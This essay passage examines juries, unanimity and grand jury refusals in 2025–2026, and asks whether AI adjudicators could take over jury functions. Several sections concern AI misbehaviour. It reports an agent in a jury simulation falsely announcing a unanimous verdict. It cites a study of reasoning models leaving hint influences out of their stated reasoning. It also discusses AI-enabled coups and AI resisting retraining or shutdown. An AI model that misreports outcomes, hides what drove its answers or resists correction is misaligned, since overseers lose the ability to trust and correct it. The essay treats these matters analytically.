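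The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1998 that requiring unanimity could lead juries to convict more innocent people. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the result only if the other eleven vote guilty. A juror who realizes this may decide that eleven people who saw the same trial are probably right, and vote guilty despite having doubts. If several jurors do this, each relies on confidence the others do not have. But the model leaves out deliberation, in which jurors can tell each other their doubts.

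The Supreme Court has been less strict about size. It allowed criminal juries of six in 1970 and rejected juries of five in 1978. Smaller juries are less likely to include members of minority groups. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, the probability that a randomly drawn jury of *n* includes at least one member of the group is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 72 percent for a jury of twelve and 47 percent for a jury of six. In 1997 Michael Saks and Mollie Marti combined the results of 17 studies and found that larger juries included minorities more often, deliberated longer, and hung more often.

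### Federal grand juries in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, federal grand juries in the United States almost never refused to indict. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in the last decade of published data, the most refusals, or "no bills", in a single year was 23, in 2007. Federal authorities began 68,413 criminal cases that year, about 3,000 for every refusal.

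In the summer of 2025, grand juries in Washington began repeatedly refusing to approve charges. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025) describes the early cases. Sidney Reid was filming officers as they handed a suspect over to immigration agents, and prosecutors said she injured an FBI agent's hand in the struggle that followed. Three grand juries refused to charge her with a felony. Another refused to approve a felony charge against Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Grand jurors also refused to charge a man who, while in police custody, had told the police that he was drunk and had intellectual disabilities and then threatened the president.

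Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker*, looked for every known refusal in the year from 21 January 2025, on behalf of an association of defence lawyers. Salky found 13 cases, nine in Washington, two in eastern Virginia and two in the Chicago area. Six concerned alleged assaults on federal officers and two concerned threats against the president. Three were ordinary gun cases, in which prosecutors accused someone with a criminal record of having a firearm. The other two were Comey's, in which the jurors refused one charge, and James's, in which two grand juries refused after a judge threw out an earlier indictment.

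More refusals followed in 2026. Prosecutors in Washington failed to obtain charges against six Democratic members of Congress who had made a video telling the armed forces to refuse unlawful orders. On 27 October a Washington grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, according to two unnamed people familiar with the case cited in Richer and Tucker's *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026). Hutchinson had testified to Congress in 2022 about Trump's behaviour during the attack on the Capitol, and prosecutors wanted to charge her with lying to Congress, according to ABC News' *DOJ fails to get indictment against ex-Trump aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026). Three days later, grand jurors in the city refused to charge someone accused of voting in two places in 2024, according to a New York Times report cited in Raw Story's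 *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026).

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2007 peak. The older figures covered the whole country and, as Salky explains, counted a refusal only if the prosecutor then brought no charges. The refusals in Reid's and Dunn's cases would not have counted, because prosecutors charged both with lesser offences. The new list is also incomplete, because courts have no consistent practice for disclosing refusals. Salky found none in the records of the other 91 federal districts, although the Los Angeles Times had reported several in Los Angeles. The refusal in the lawmakers' case became public only because someone told journalists.

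It is therefore unclear whether grand juries nationwide refuse to indict more often now than in 2007. The large number of refusals from one city seems new, as does the fact that several protected the president's opponents. Better data may follow, because in March 2026 the chief federal judge in Washington ordered grand juries to report every refusal to a judge. In September, CREW, a watchdog group, proposed a national rule requiring notice of refusals.

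### Weak evidence or an unjust prosecution

Grand jurors vote in secret and give no reasons, so outsiders can only guess why they refused to charge Cassidy Hutchinson. In Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026), the journalist Jacob Sullum infers that the jurors shared a senator's concern about political prosecutions, and he also thinks the evidence in such cases has been inadequate. Either could explain the vote. Much of Hutchinson's disputed testimony was about what someone else had told her, which makes it hard to prove that she lied.

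Reid's case is a little more informative because a judge looked at the same accusation. Zelinsky and Reiser report that a magistrate judge found probable cause that Reid had committed the offence, the standard grand jurors are supposed to apply. Three grand juries declined to indict. They may have doubted the agents' account, or they may have accepted it and thought that a scuffle did not deserve a felony charge with a maximum sentence of eight years. The second explanation would be close to an acquittal on conscience.

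Local politics is another possible explanation. Trump won about 6 percent of the vote in Washington in 2024, so a grand jury there may include nobody who supports him. But trial juries elsewhere have also resisted. Salky lists 13 jury trials of people accused of assaulting or obstructing officers during immigration enforcement, and ten ended in acquittal, including trials in Kentucky and Florida. In federal criminal trials generally, about 12 percent of defendants were acquitted in the year to March 2025. The sample is small, and it is unusual because prosecutors had dropped many other cases before trial, but it shows that the resistance was not confined to one Democratic city.

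A grand jury's veto can also protect the guilty. After a Mississippi jury acquitted Emmett Till's killers of murder in 1955, the state could still prosecute them for kidnapping. The two men had admitted taking Till from his great-uncle's house, but a grand jury refused to indict them.

### How prosecutors get round a refusal

A no bill is not final. The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that a prosecutor can present the same case to another grand jury. Justice Department policy requires the district's chief prosecutor to approve this, but Zelinsky and Reiser cite reports that a senior official told prosecutors simply to assemble new grand juries after refusals. They argue that this defeats the purpose of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires a grand jury's approval for serious federal charges. The 1920 decision makes that argument difficult to win in court, but the practical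 concern is sound. If each grand jury independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing a weak case, a prosecutor who could try three times would have about a 49 percent chance of getting an indictment (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488).

In one of the Washington gun cases, a grand jury refused to indict a man named Wilson, and a second one approved the charge. But the case was dismissed in April 2026, according to Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia*.

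Prosecutors can also reduce the charge to a misdemeanour, a minor offence that needs no grand jury. They did this with Reid and Dunn, and trial juries acquitted both. In colonial New York, grand jurors refused in 1734 to indict the printer John Peter Zenger for criticising the governor. The authorities charged him without their approval, and a trial jury acquitted him too. Prosecutors who bypass a grand jury in these ways must still persuade a trial jury, unless the defendant pleads guilty.

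In October 2026 prosecutors bypassed the grand jury in a third case against Comey by filing an information, a charging document that only the prosecutor signs. Vance (2026), a former federal prosecutor, explains in *Another Really Bad Day in Court for Trump* that a serious federal charge can normally proceed this way only if the defendant agrees, which Comey had not done. Prosecutors were trying to stop the legal time limit from running out, and the filing's effect is an open legal question, according to Law360's *DOJ's New Comey Case May Get Stuck In Procedural Weeds*. At the end of October the judge postponed a decision while prosecutors sought an indictment, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. judge puts off decision in Comey case* (2026).

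Prosecutors charged two former FBI officials by yet another route, a criminal complaint, which they normally use when they need to arrest someone quickly. KSL's *Judge dismisses complaint against 2 ex-FBI officials accused of lying to Congress* reports that a magistrate judge dismissed the complaint on 2 November and questioned why prosecutors had not gone to a grand jury, though they may still seek an indictment. The grand jury's veto thus depends partly on judges who are willing to enforce it.

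### The mathematics of refusal

Suppose an official gives an improper order that succeeds only if twelve people all cooperate, and each would refuse with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the probability that all twelve obey is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, which leaves a 72 percent chance that at least one refuses. A group of mostly obedient people can therefore be a fairly strong check, as long as the order needs every one of them.

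The calculation changes if the twelve people's decisions are correlated, for example because they share a prejudice, watch the same news or fear the same boss. The beta-binomial model is a standard way to represent this. It assumes that all twelve people have the same probability, *q*, of refusing a given order, and that *q* varies between orders according to a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The average of *q* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between any two people's decisions is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

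With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9, the average probability of refusal is still 0.1, but the correlation is 0.5. Nearly everyone obeys most orders and refuses the same few. The probability that all twelve obey is the product of (0.9 + *i*)/(1 + *i*) for *i* from 0 to 11, which is about 73 percent, so the probability that at least one refuses is only about 27 percent. If the twelve are identical copies that always decide alike, that probability is 10 percent, the same as for a single person.

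Correlation also weakens majority voting. The table applies the same three levels of correlation to the twelve people and to a Condorcet majority of eleven voters, each right 60 percent of the time.

| Correlation | At least one of 12 refuses an improper order | Majority of 11 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 72% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 61% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 10% | 60% |

A veto also blocks some proper decisions. If each of the twelve independently refused 1 percent of proper orders, together they would block 11 percent of them. Requiring more people to refuse reduces this problem but weakens the veto. If 23 grand jurors each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, twelve or more would refuse in about one in two million cases. A no bill from a full grand jury therefore suggests that doubts were widespread, not limited to one or two members.

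### Correlated error in language models

A company could make an AI adjudicator look like a jury by running twelve copies and requiring them all to agree. The extra copies would add little, and using several different models would help only if they made different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The questions had four options, so two models guessing at random among the wrong ones would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

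*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem. Models that graded other models' answers gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend continues, a second check will become less useful even as each check becomes more reliable.

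Neither team measured whether models refuse the same improper orders. Models may make the same mistakes on exam questions because their training data is similar, while refusals depend more on how each company wants its model to behave. *Blind Refusal* found large differences between companies' models in what they refuse. If twelve copies were divided equally among three models that decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal in the example above would be 27 percent. This is nearly three times the chance with twelve copies of one model, but far below the 72 percent for independent people.

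Jurors are not fully independent either. No researcher has measured how strongly refusals correlate among people and among models given the same set of orders, so the size of the jury's advantage is unknown.

### Twelve AI agents in a jury room

If jurors never withdrew their vetoes, most trials would end without a verdict, so a jury also needs members who can change their minds. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) tested this with the plot of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a single juror slowly persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murdering his father. Twelve copies of a model played the jurors, and each received the evidence and a description of its character's personality, prejudices and main arguments. The copies voted after every twelve turns of discussion, and a run ended when they all agreed or when three votes in a row brought no change.

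Ersoz ran the trial 18 times, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. Seventeen runs ended in a hung jury and one, with Llama, in acquittal. The agents repeated the evidence and the arguments from the film but seldom changed their votes.

| Average vote changes per run | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting votes assigned as in the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
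| Starting votes assigned, with an instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No starting votes assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Sometimes a Llama agent ended the discussion by falsely announcing that the jury was unanimous and adding stage directions as if the film were over. A system that relied on the agents' reported verdict instead of counting votes could have recorded a conviction that some of them opposed.

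Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o was more rigid because its developer had trained it more heavily on human feedback to be safe and consistent. Two models are too few to support that explanation, since they differ in many other ways. Ersoz also accepts that the details of GPT-4o's training are not public. The study, from May 2026, had only three runs in each condition, and both models were already old by then.

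The comparison with people is weaker still, because the experiment had no human jurors and the film is a poor substitute for them. Going by Kalven and Zeisel's data, a real jury that began with eleven votes to convict would almost certainly have convicted, so a human group probably would not have followed the plot either. In two of the three conditions, the instructions told each agent how to vote at the start, so an agent that kept its vote may just have been staying in character. The three chatbots in the University of North Carolina's mock trial were not assigned votes, and they did reach agreement.

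The agents' stubbornness has some value, if only as a veto. The dissenter held out against eleven opponents, which human jurors seldom do. But it dissented because Ersoz's instructions gave it that role. Whoever writes the instructions for such a jury can also leave the dissenter out, whereas a prosecutor facing real jurors has to risk one of them objecting.

### The argument from many hands

Juries are a formal version of a much older check on power. Rulers have needed soldiers, clerks, police officers and engineers to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Their commanders refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

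Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controls the systems no longer needs many people to cooperate. For example, a government would not have to persuade anyone to compile a list of its critics if software could do it.

The check has often failed even when no AI was involved. At Józefów in Poland in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men offered to excuse those who felt unable to take part in shooting the town's Jews. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen men accepted the offer at once. More dropped out later, but the rest killed about 1,500 people. Those who refused had no veto, because others could take their place.

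Correlation has the opposite effect in such cases. Suppose an order fails only if at least half of twelve people refuse it, and each refuses with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the order fails about 0.05 percent of the time. If they all make the same decision, it fails 10 percent of the time. A varied group is therefore the better check when one refusal can block an order, but not when those who refuse are easy to replace, because then many people have to refuse together.

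This matters for AI models, whose copies do refuse together. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, includes a version of the many-hands argument. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally required, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

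If Claude follows this instruction, someone who relies on it for a whole workforce could lose all of it at once. That would be a stronger obstacle than a dozen men stepping out of line at Józefów. But if Claude misjudges a case, every copy is likely to misjudge it, and there is no varied group in which one member might notice the mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that copies with the same weights make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

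The refusal also lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown, even when it disagrees. This is reasonable, because a model that resisted correction due to a mistaken belief could be very dangerous. But it means that if Claude refuses an order from Anthropic, it can't stop the company from training a successor that obeys. People who want a more obedient model can also use another company's, or download a model's weights and train it not to refuse.

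A jury's veto is less vulnerable to automation than the soldiers' veto. A government needs soldiers for the work they do, so machines that do that work make them unnecessary. Guards can lock a person up without a jury's agreement, so the state needs jurors only because the law requires their consent. A citizen panel with a veto over an AI system would be needed for the same reason. Better AI does not remove the legal requirement, but it could make the requirement easier to ignore if the state replaced the guards and court officials who now insist on a verdict with machines that would act without one.

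## Legitimacy

A jury has sociological legitimacy when people accept that its verdict settles the matter, as guards do when they release an acquitted defendant. Researchers can measure this acceptance with surveys. A jury has normative legitimacy when it is entitled to the last word, which surveys can't establish. Many white Mississippians accepted the acquittal of Emmett Till's killers, but the all-white jury had little claim to anyone's acceptance. Conversely, an AI adjudicator could decide cases fairly and accurately while most people refused to respect its rulings.

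### Judges who are liable to judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a reason to keep people in charge of verdicts even if machines become better at reaching them. Their argument concerns entitlement, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so nobody should judge others from a position above them.
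2. Whoever judges a citizen should therefore be liable to the same kind of judgement, so that the two could in principle swap places.
3. Jurors meet this condition, because they go back to ordinary life after the trial and any of them could be a defendant next year.
4. An AI does not meet it, because no court will ever try it and it has no liberty to lose.

An AI is therefore not entitled to convict anyone, however good its verdicts are. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call the condition role-reversibility. They claim that it is among the best reasons for keeping juries, not that it explains why juries first arose.

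The condition that jurors could "swap places" with defendants can be read literally or loosely. Jurors in American federal courts must be citizens, and a citizen cannot commit the crime of re-entry after deportation, which is one of the most common federal charges. Read literally, the condition would disqualify every jury that tries such a case. On a looser reading, jurors need only live under the criminal law and be able to face trial for something. But professional judges can face trial too, for drunk driving for example. The looser reading is therefore a reason to prefer people to an AI, but not to prefer juries to judges.

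A defender of juries could answer that role-reversibility comes in degrees. A judge serves for decades and is very unlikely ever to be tried, while a juror is back among the potential defendants within weeks. This is reasonable, but if the condition comes in degrees, a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh it. Suppose that out of 1,000 innocent defendants, juries would convict 20 and an AI would convict 10. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either. Keeping the jury would then convict ten more innocent people so that all 1,000 could be judged by people who might one day be defendants themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson built their argument not to depend on accuracy, so it gives no way of deciding whether ten is too many.

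The argument for a role-reversible judge is about equality among all citizens, who also have an interest in how the state convicts people. On this argument, the right to such a judge does not belong only to the defendant, so letting defendants choose would not settle the matter, even though innocent ones would probably choose the AI. American federal law is similar in its treatment of juries, since a defendant can give one up only if the prosecutor and the judge agree.

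Role-reversibility counts heavily against an AI that decides questions of dishonesty but hardly at all against one that issues speeding fines, because the first has much more left to decide. One could argue that people who are liable to judgement still make the decision in both cases, and the AI only carries it out. The legislators who introduced the AI would have to live under its verdicts, just as they can already get speeding fines from cameras. But legislators approve a general rule before they know who will break it, and convicting a particular person is a further decision. That decision is almost nothing for a speed camera and substantial when it requires finding a defendant "dishonest".

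### Who bears the weight of a conviction

The political theorist Chakravarti, in *AI is showing up in court cases*, instead bases the jury's entitlement on responsibility. She argues that a state should punish someone only if people take responsibility for the punishment, and that jurors do this by struggling with their doubts. She draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the rule of reasonable doubt to the Middle Ages, when Christian jurors feared passing judgement because they believed it belonged to God. By the 1700s courts had settled on a formula that let jurors convict without being certain. Whitman also suggests that unanimity gives jurors "moral comfort", because twelve people share the responsibility.

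The history of the reasonable doubt rule makes it harder to defend juries as a protection for defendants. Whitman's *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008) argues that the rule originally protected jurors' souls, not defendants. Sharing responsibility also makes each person feel less responsible, which is why some armies gave one member of a firing squad a blank cartridge. A judge who sits alone has to sign the judgment and defend it in public, while a juror shares the verdict with eleven others and never has to explain it. A single judge is therefore better than a jury if the aim is for someone to bear full responsibility for a conviction.

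Innocent defendants benefit if the emotional burden of convicting someone makes jurors more reluctant to do so on doubtful evidence. But a developer could offer them the same protection by requiring stronger evidence before an AI convicts. Guilty defendants gain less, though some may care that the people who sent them to prison found the decision hard.

The remaining argument is that a community should not lock people up unless some of its members have to take responsibility for the decision, whether or not this benefits defendants. That is plausible for prison sentences, but a similar claim about parking fines would be much less so. The argument also counts against having a human sign an AI's draft without thinking about the case, since that person would be formally responsible without having faced the decision.

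Chakravarti adds that AI measures only the amount of uncertainty, whereas jurors must ask whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means the evidence is too weak. This claim about what AI can do is less convincing, because the chatbots in the University of North Carolina's mock trial talked through their disagreement and acquitted over a specific gap in the evidence. They had no personal stake in being wrong, and the argument about moral weight depends only on that.

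### How fair people think AI judges are

Whether people accept AI judges is easier to study than whether those judges are entitled to rule. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with Americans. Each participant read a short story about a man who lost his case, then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 1,710 participants, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a damaged camera, or a court either denied him bail on a drugs charge or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second, with 5,086 participants, used only the bail story.

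The researchers varied three things at random. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. If the algorithm held the hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply.

| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
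| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable instead of opaque reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, participants thought an algorithm that offered a hearing and understandable reasoning was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that institutions could make up for the unpopularity of AI judges by giving people more procedure.

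But the gap closed only because the human judge offered less. When both held a hearing, participants rated the algorithm about 0.65 points lower than the human judge. When neither did, the gap was 0.52 points, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The result is therefore most useful where people currently get a hurried decision on paper. Defendants before a jury already have a hearing, although they get no explanation of the verdict. Neither experiment included a jury, so the size of the gap between juries and AI is unknown.

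The participants seemed to care more about the decider's competence than about whether John was understood or heard. Although they had read that the algorithm was very accurate, they thought it less accurate than the human, and this belief accounted for about 29 percent of the gap. Doubts about how thoroughly it considered the facts accounted for 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decider understood John's point of view accounted for only 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John felt able to put his case accounted for 2 percent. These percentages rest on statistical assumptions that the researchers could not check. If the percentages are roughly right, a good public record of accuracy would increase acceptance more than a sympathetic manner would.

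The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. In the first experiment's regression results, an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence scored about 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused the refund scored about 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust arbitration. Many participants may also have called the sentencing procedure fair because they thought the defendant deserved the result. He had robbed a bank with a gun, and a frightened cashier had died of a heart attack.

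### A human in the loop

Courts are more likely to give a judge an AI's recommendation than to replace the judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement, in which the human makes the final decision, in two further experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments confirmed that people see algorithms as less fair than human judges. The human's review of the recommendation was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* in the Dutch law journal NJB.

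Adding a human reviewer, even for a minimal review, closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token human reviewer makes people accept a badly flawed algorithm.

People can accept a procedure as legitimate even when it isn't entitled to that acceptance. The cheapest way for a court to win acceptance would be to hire someone to glance at each AI recommendation and sign it. Most people would find this procedure as fair as a human judge, even if the reviewer never caught a mistake. Surveys of perceived fairness are therefore a poor test of whether human oversight works. A citizen panel could win the same undeserved trust if it met, looked at a few cases and changed nothing.

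### Juries and experts in content moderation

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) included a jury outside the courts. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users real posts, chosen because they divided opinion, that might have broken the platform's rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence. Each participant saw four decisions, one supposedly made by a paid contractor, one by an algorithm, one by a panel of experts and one by a "digital jury" of Facebook users. The researchers randomly assigned both the post and the decision to remove it or leave it up.

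Participants then answered five questions, such as whether the process was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers gave a legitimacy score from 5 to 25, with an average of about 17.7. The researchers expected the jury to do best because it was independent and democratic, but it scored 1.7 points below the experts, and the algorithm scored 1.8 points below them. With so few participants, the true difference between the jury and the algorithm could be more than a point in either direction.

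At the end, participants named the processes they trusted most and those they thought most and least impartial.

| Process | Most trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 51% | 13% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 18% | 36% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 9% | 46% |

(Some participants named more than one process.)

More than a third thought the jury was the least impartial of the four, and half thought the algorithm was the most impartial. People who want fellow citizens to represent them may also suspect those citizens of taking sides. Still, 42 percent of participants said in some form that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, so the jury probably benefited from its size, though not from its members' lack of expertise.

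People's agreement with the decision affected perceived legitimacy more than any difference between the processes, as Pan and colleagues had predicted. This limits how much legitimacy an institution can gain by changing who decides. Any decision on a divisive post will disappoint a large group of people, and many of them will think less of the process.

The comparison with courts is loose. The participants read only a brief description of each process, with nothing resembling an oath, a judge's directions or a day of evidence. They were also onlookers, and someone whose own post had been removed might care more about who removed it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the word "jury" will win acceptance by itself.

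### The English dispute over jury trials

The government recently tried to remove juries from many criminal trials in England and Wales. The Crown Court, which holds jury trials, had a backlog of nearly 81,000 cases at the end of June 2026, almost double the 2020 figure (Tobin, 2026, *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash*). Almost a third had been waiting at least a year.

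In 2025 David Lammy, then justice secretary, argued that fewer jury trials would mean faster justice. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), introduced in February, would have created a new division of the Crown Court in which judges sitting alone tried moderately serious cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less. Many lawyers and politicians objected, and on 4 October Andy Burnham's new government dropped the plan for the new division. But the ministry's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) kept several other limits on juries.

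| Proposal | Bill of February 2026 | Plan of 4 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone for cases likely to bring three years or less | Included | Dropped |
| Judge alone for long, technical fraud trials | Included | Kept |
| End of the defendant's right to choose a jury in cases of middling seriousness | Included | Kept |
| Longer maximum sentences in magistrates' courts | Included | Kept |

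The government now relies more on magistrates, who try less serious cases without a jury. Most are trained volunteers who sit in panels with a legal adviser, so some of the work will pass from jurors to other lay people. But officials select magistrates, who then sit for years. It is also unclear whether there will be enough of them. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called the target of 21,000 magistrates by 2029 unrealistic, since there were about 15,000 in 2025. The government replied that it was on track, with 655 appointments between April and June 2026.

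The retreat shows that juries have defenders strong enough to stop a government that had a serious backlog and a bill already before Parliament. It is weaker evidence of public opinion, because the best-documented opponents were lawyers and politicians, and criminal barristers earn part of their living from jury trials. Burnham could also drop a predecessor's policy with little damage to his own reputation. Some of the opposition was about evidence rather than principle. The committee thought the government should have given firmer proof that trials without juries would save time, and better figures could answer that objection.

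Attachment to juries also seems to depend on how serious the case is. Magistrates already deal with more than nine in ten criminal cases in England and Wales, and few people campaign for juries in those cases. Tobin reports that the head of the Criminal Bar Association welcomed the retreat but warned that "a severe threat to our trial by jury remains", because defendants will lose the right to choose one. The government still went ahead with that change.

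The dispute was between juries and human judges, so it provides little direct evidence about AI. Given the experiments on perceived fairness, a plan to replace juries with AI would probably have met more resistance. A plan to let AI help judges might meet less resistance, even if the judges came to rely on it heavily.

A jury also has a weaker claim to decide a case if the defendant and the victim must wait years for it, because evidence fades and some defendants spend the wait in prison. Critics of the bill blamed the delays on years of underfunding, not on juries. If they are right, the backlog is a reason to spend more on courts. But governments with limited money must choose what to fund, and an AI adjudicator with no waiting time will look attractive to them.

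### Jury service and voting

The US Supreme Court said in 1991 that, apart from voting, jury duty is most citizens' best chance to take part in democracy. If taking part makes people better citizens, it could strengthen the jury's claim to authority. Seeing a court from the inside may also make jurors more willing to accept its decisions.

Gastil and colleagues found that people voted more after serving on criminal juries but not civil ones. The increase came among people who had rarely voted before. The researchers matched court records with the voting histories of more than 13,000 jurors in eight American counties. Some trials ended before the jury deliberated, for example because the defendant pleaded guilty. Jurors have no control over that, so those who never deliberated make a good comparison group.

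This is good evidence of a real benefit, because it relies on what people did rather than what they said in a survey. But the benefit is small and reaches few people, because few cases go to trial. It also does nothing for the person on trial, who could fairly object to being judged by twelve beginners for the jurors' benefit. An AI adjudicator would not provide this experience, but neither does a judge, and a state that wants more people to vote has cheaper ways to encourage voting.

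### Unexplained verdicts and artificial reasons

A convicted defendant may never learn why the jury believed one witness over another. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons if the defendant can understand the verdict in some other way, such as through the judge's directions. Belgium had failed to ensure this, because the questions its jury answered were too vague.

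Juries can explain their verdicts, as Spanish jurors must do briefly. But Spanish courts have overturned acquittals because the jurors explained them badly, so jurors there have less freedom to acquit on conscience.

An AI adjudicator can write pages of reasons for every decision, and people like getting them. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate official decisions on moving a refugee, allocating a nursery place and admitting a student to university. The study attributed each decision to either a person or an automated system. Some participants saw no explanation. Others read that the decision followed "applicable regulations" or saw the general criteria, in some cases along with how the criteria applied to the applicant or what would have changed the outcome.

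Reasons about the individual case raised perceived fairness the most. They helped the automated system more than the human, which narrowed the gap between the two and sometimes closed it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had found no such difference, but in their stories, understandable reasoning meant that anyone could retrace the steps and see how changing a fact would change the result. Henning and Langenbach tested short written explanations, which are closer to what a language model produces.

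The researchers had written these explanations themselves, and no real system had made the decisions. The reasons that raised participants' ratings had therefore not produced any decision. A real model's reasons can have the same defect. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are old now, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often. But if a defendant's surname influenced a model in the same way, its written judgment might include only the evidence.

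Human judges, too, can give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's experiment with the war crimes appeal, sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention it. A jury gives no reasons for convicting, so it at least doesn't mislead anyone about them.

Stated reasons are useful even when they are not what caused the decision, because an appeal court can check whether the facts and law they cite justify the result. An unexplained verdict gives the court much less to check. But someone who suspects prejudice needs to know what caused the decision. An investigator can look for prejudice in an AI adjudicator by rerunning the case with a different surname, but only if the court keeps the exact model and instructions it used and lets an outsider test them.

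## Which jury functions matter for automated decisions

Rerunning a case through an automated decision system with a different surname tests the whole system, not just one ruling. A jury doesn't have to choose which of these to examine, because it decides a single case and then disbands. People who oversee an automated system can examine a single decision, such as the refusal of one family's benefit, or a rule built into the system, such as the score above which it treats a claim as suspicious. They can also decide whether to allow the system to be used at all.

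| Function | A single decision | The rule built into the system | Permission to deploy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community conscience | Matters if the rule contains a word like "reasonable", and hardly at all if it is arithmetic | Matters greatly, because someone must choose which mistakes to risk | Matters, but experts must first establish how well the system works |
| Nullification | Matters when the penalty is severe and nobody else can show mercy | Hardly matters, because overseers can ask openly for a better rule | Hardly matters, because refusing permission breaks no law |
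| Distributed veto | Matters when the state wants to punish someone or take money | Matters as a check on quiet changes to the rule | Matters most when the operator is also the state, since one refusal protects everyone |
| Legitimacy | People value a hearing, but an official can also hold one | The legislature usually has a better claim to decide | Matters when no elected body has approved the system |

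Suppose a welfare office uses software to find overpaid benefits. Calculating an overpayment is arithmetic, which a jury would do more slowly and no better. But suppose that lowering the threshold for suspicion would catch 100 more cheats and wrongly accuse 300 more honest claimants. A developer can estimate those numbers, but deciding whether the trade is acceptable takes moral judgment. Developers often make that decision without anyone else recognizing it as a moral one, because it looks technical.

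The same division of labour applies to deciding whether a system may be deployed. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) presents the case for leaving AI to experts, including the philosopher of science Étienne Klein's point that agreement does not make a scientific claim true. Ter-Minassian replies that many decisions about AI depend on social effects that anyone can understand after learning a few core technical ideas. Both can be right, because testers should establish whether a system wrongly accuses 3 percent of claimants, but their training gives them no special authority to say that this rate is tolerable.

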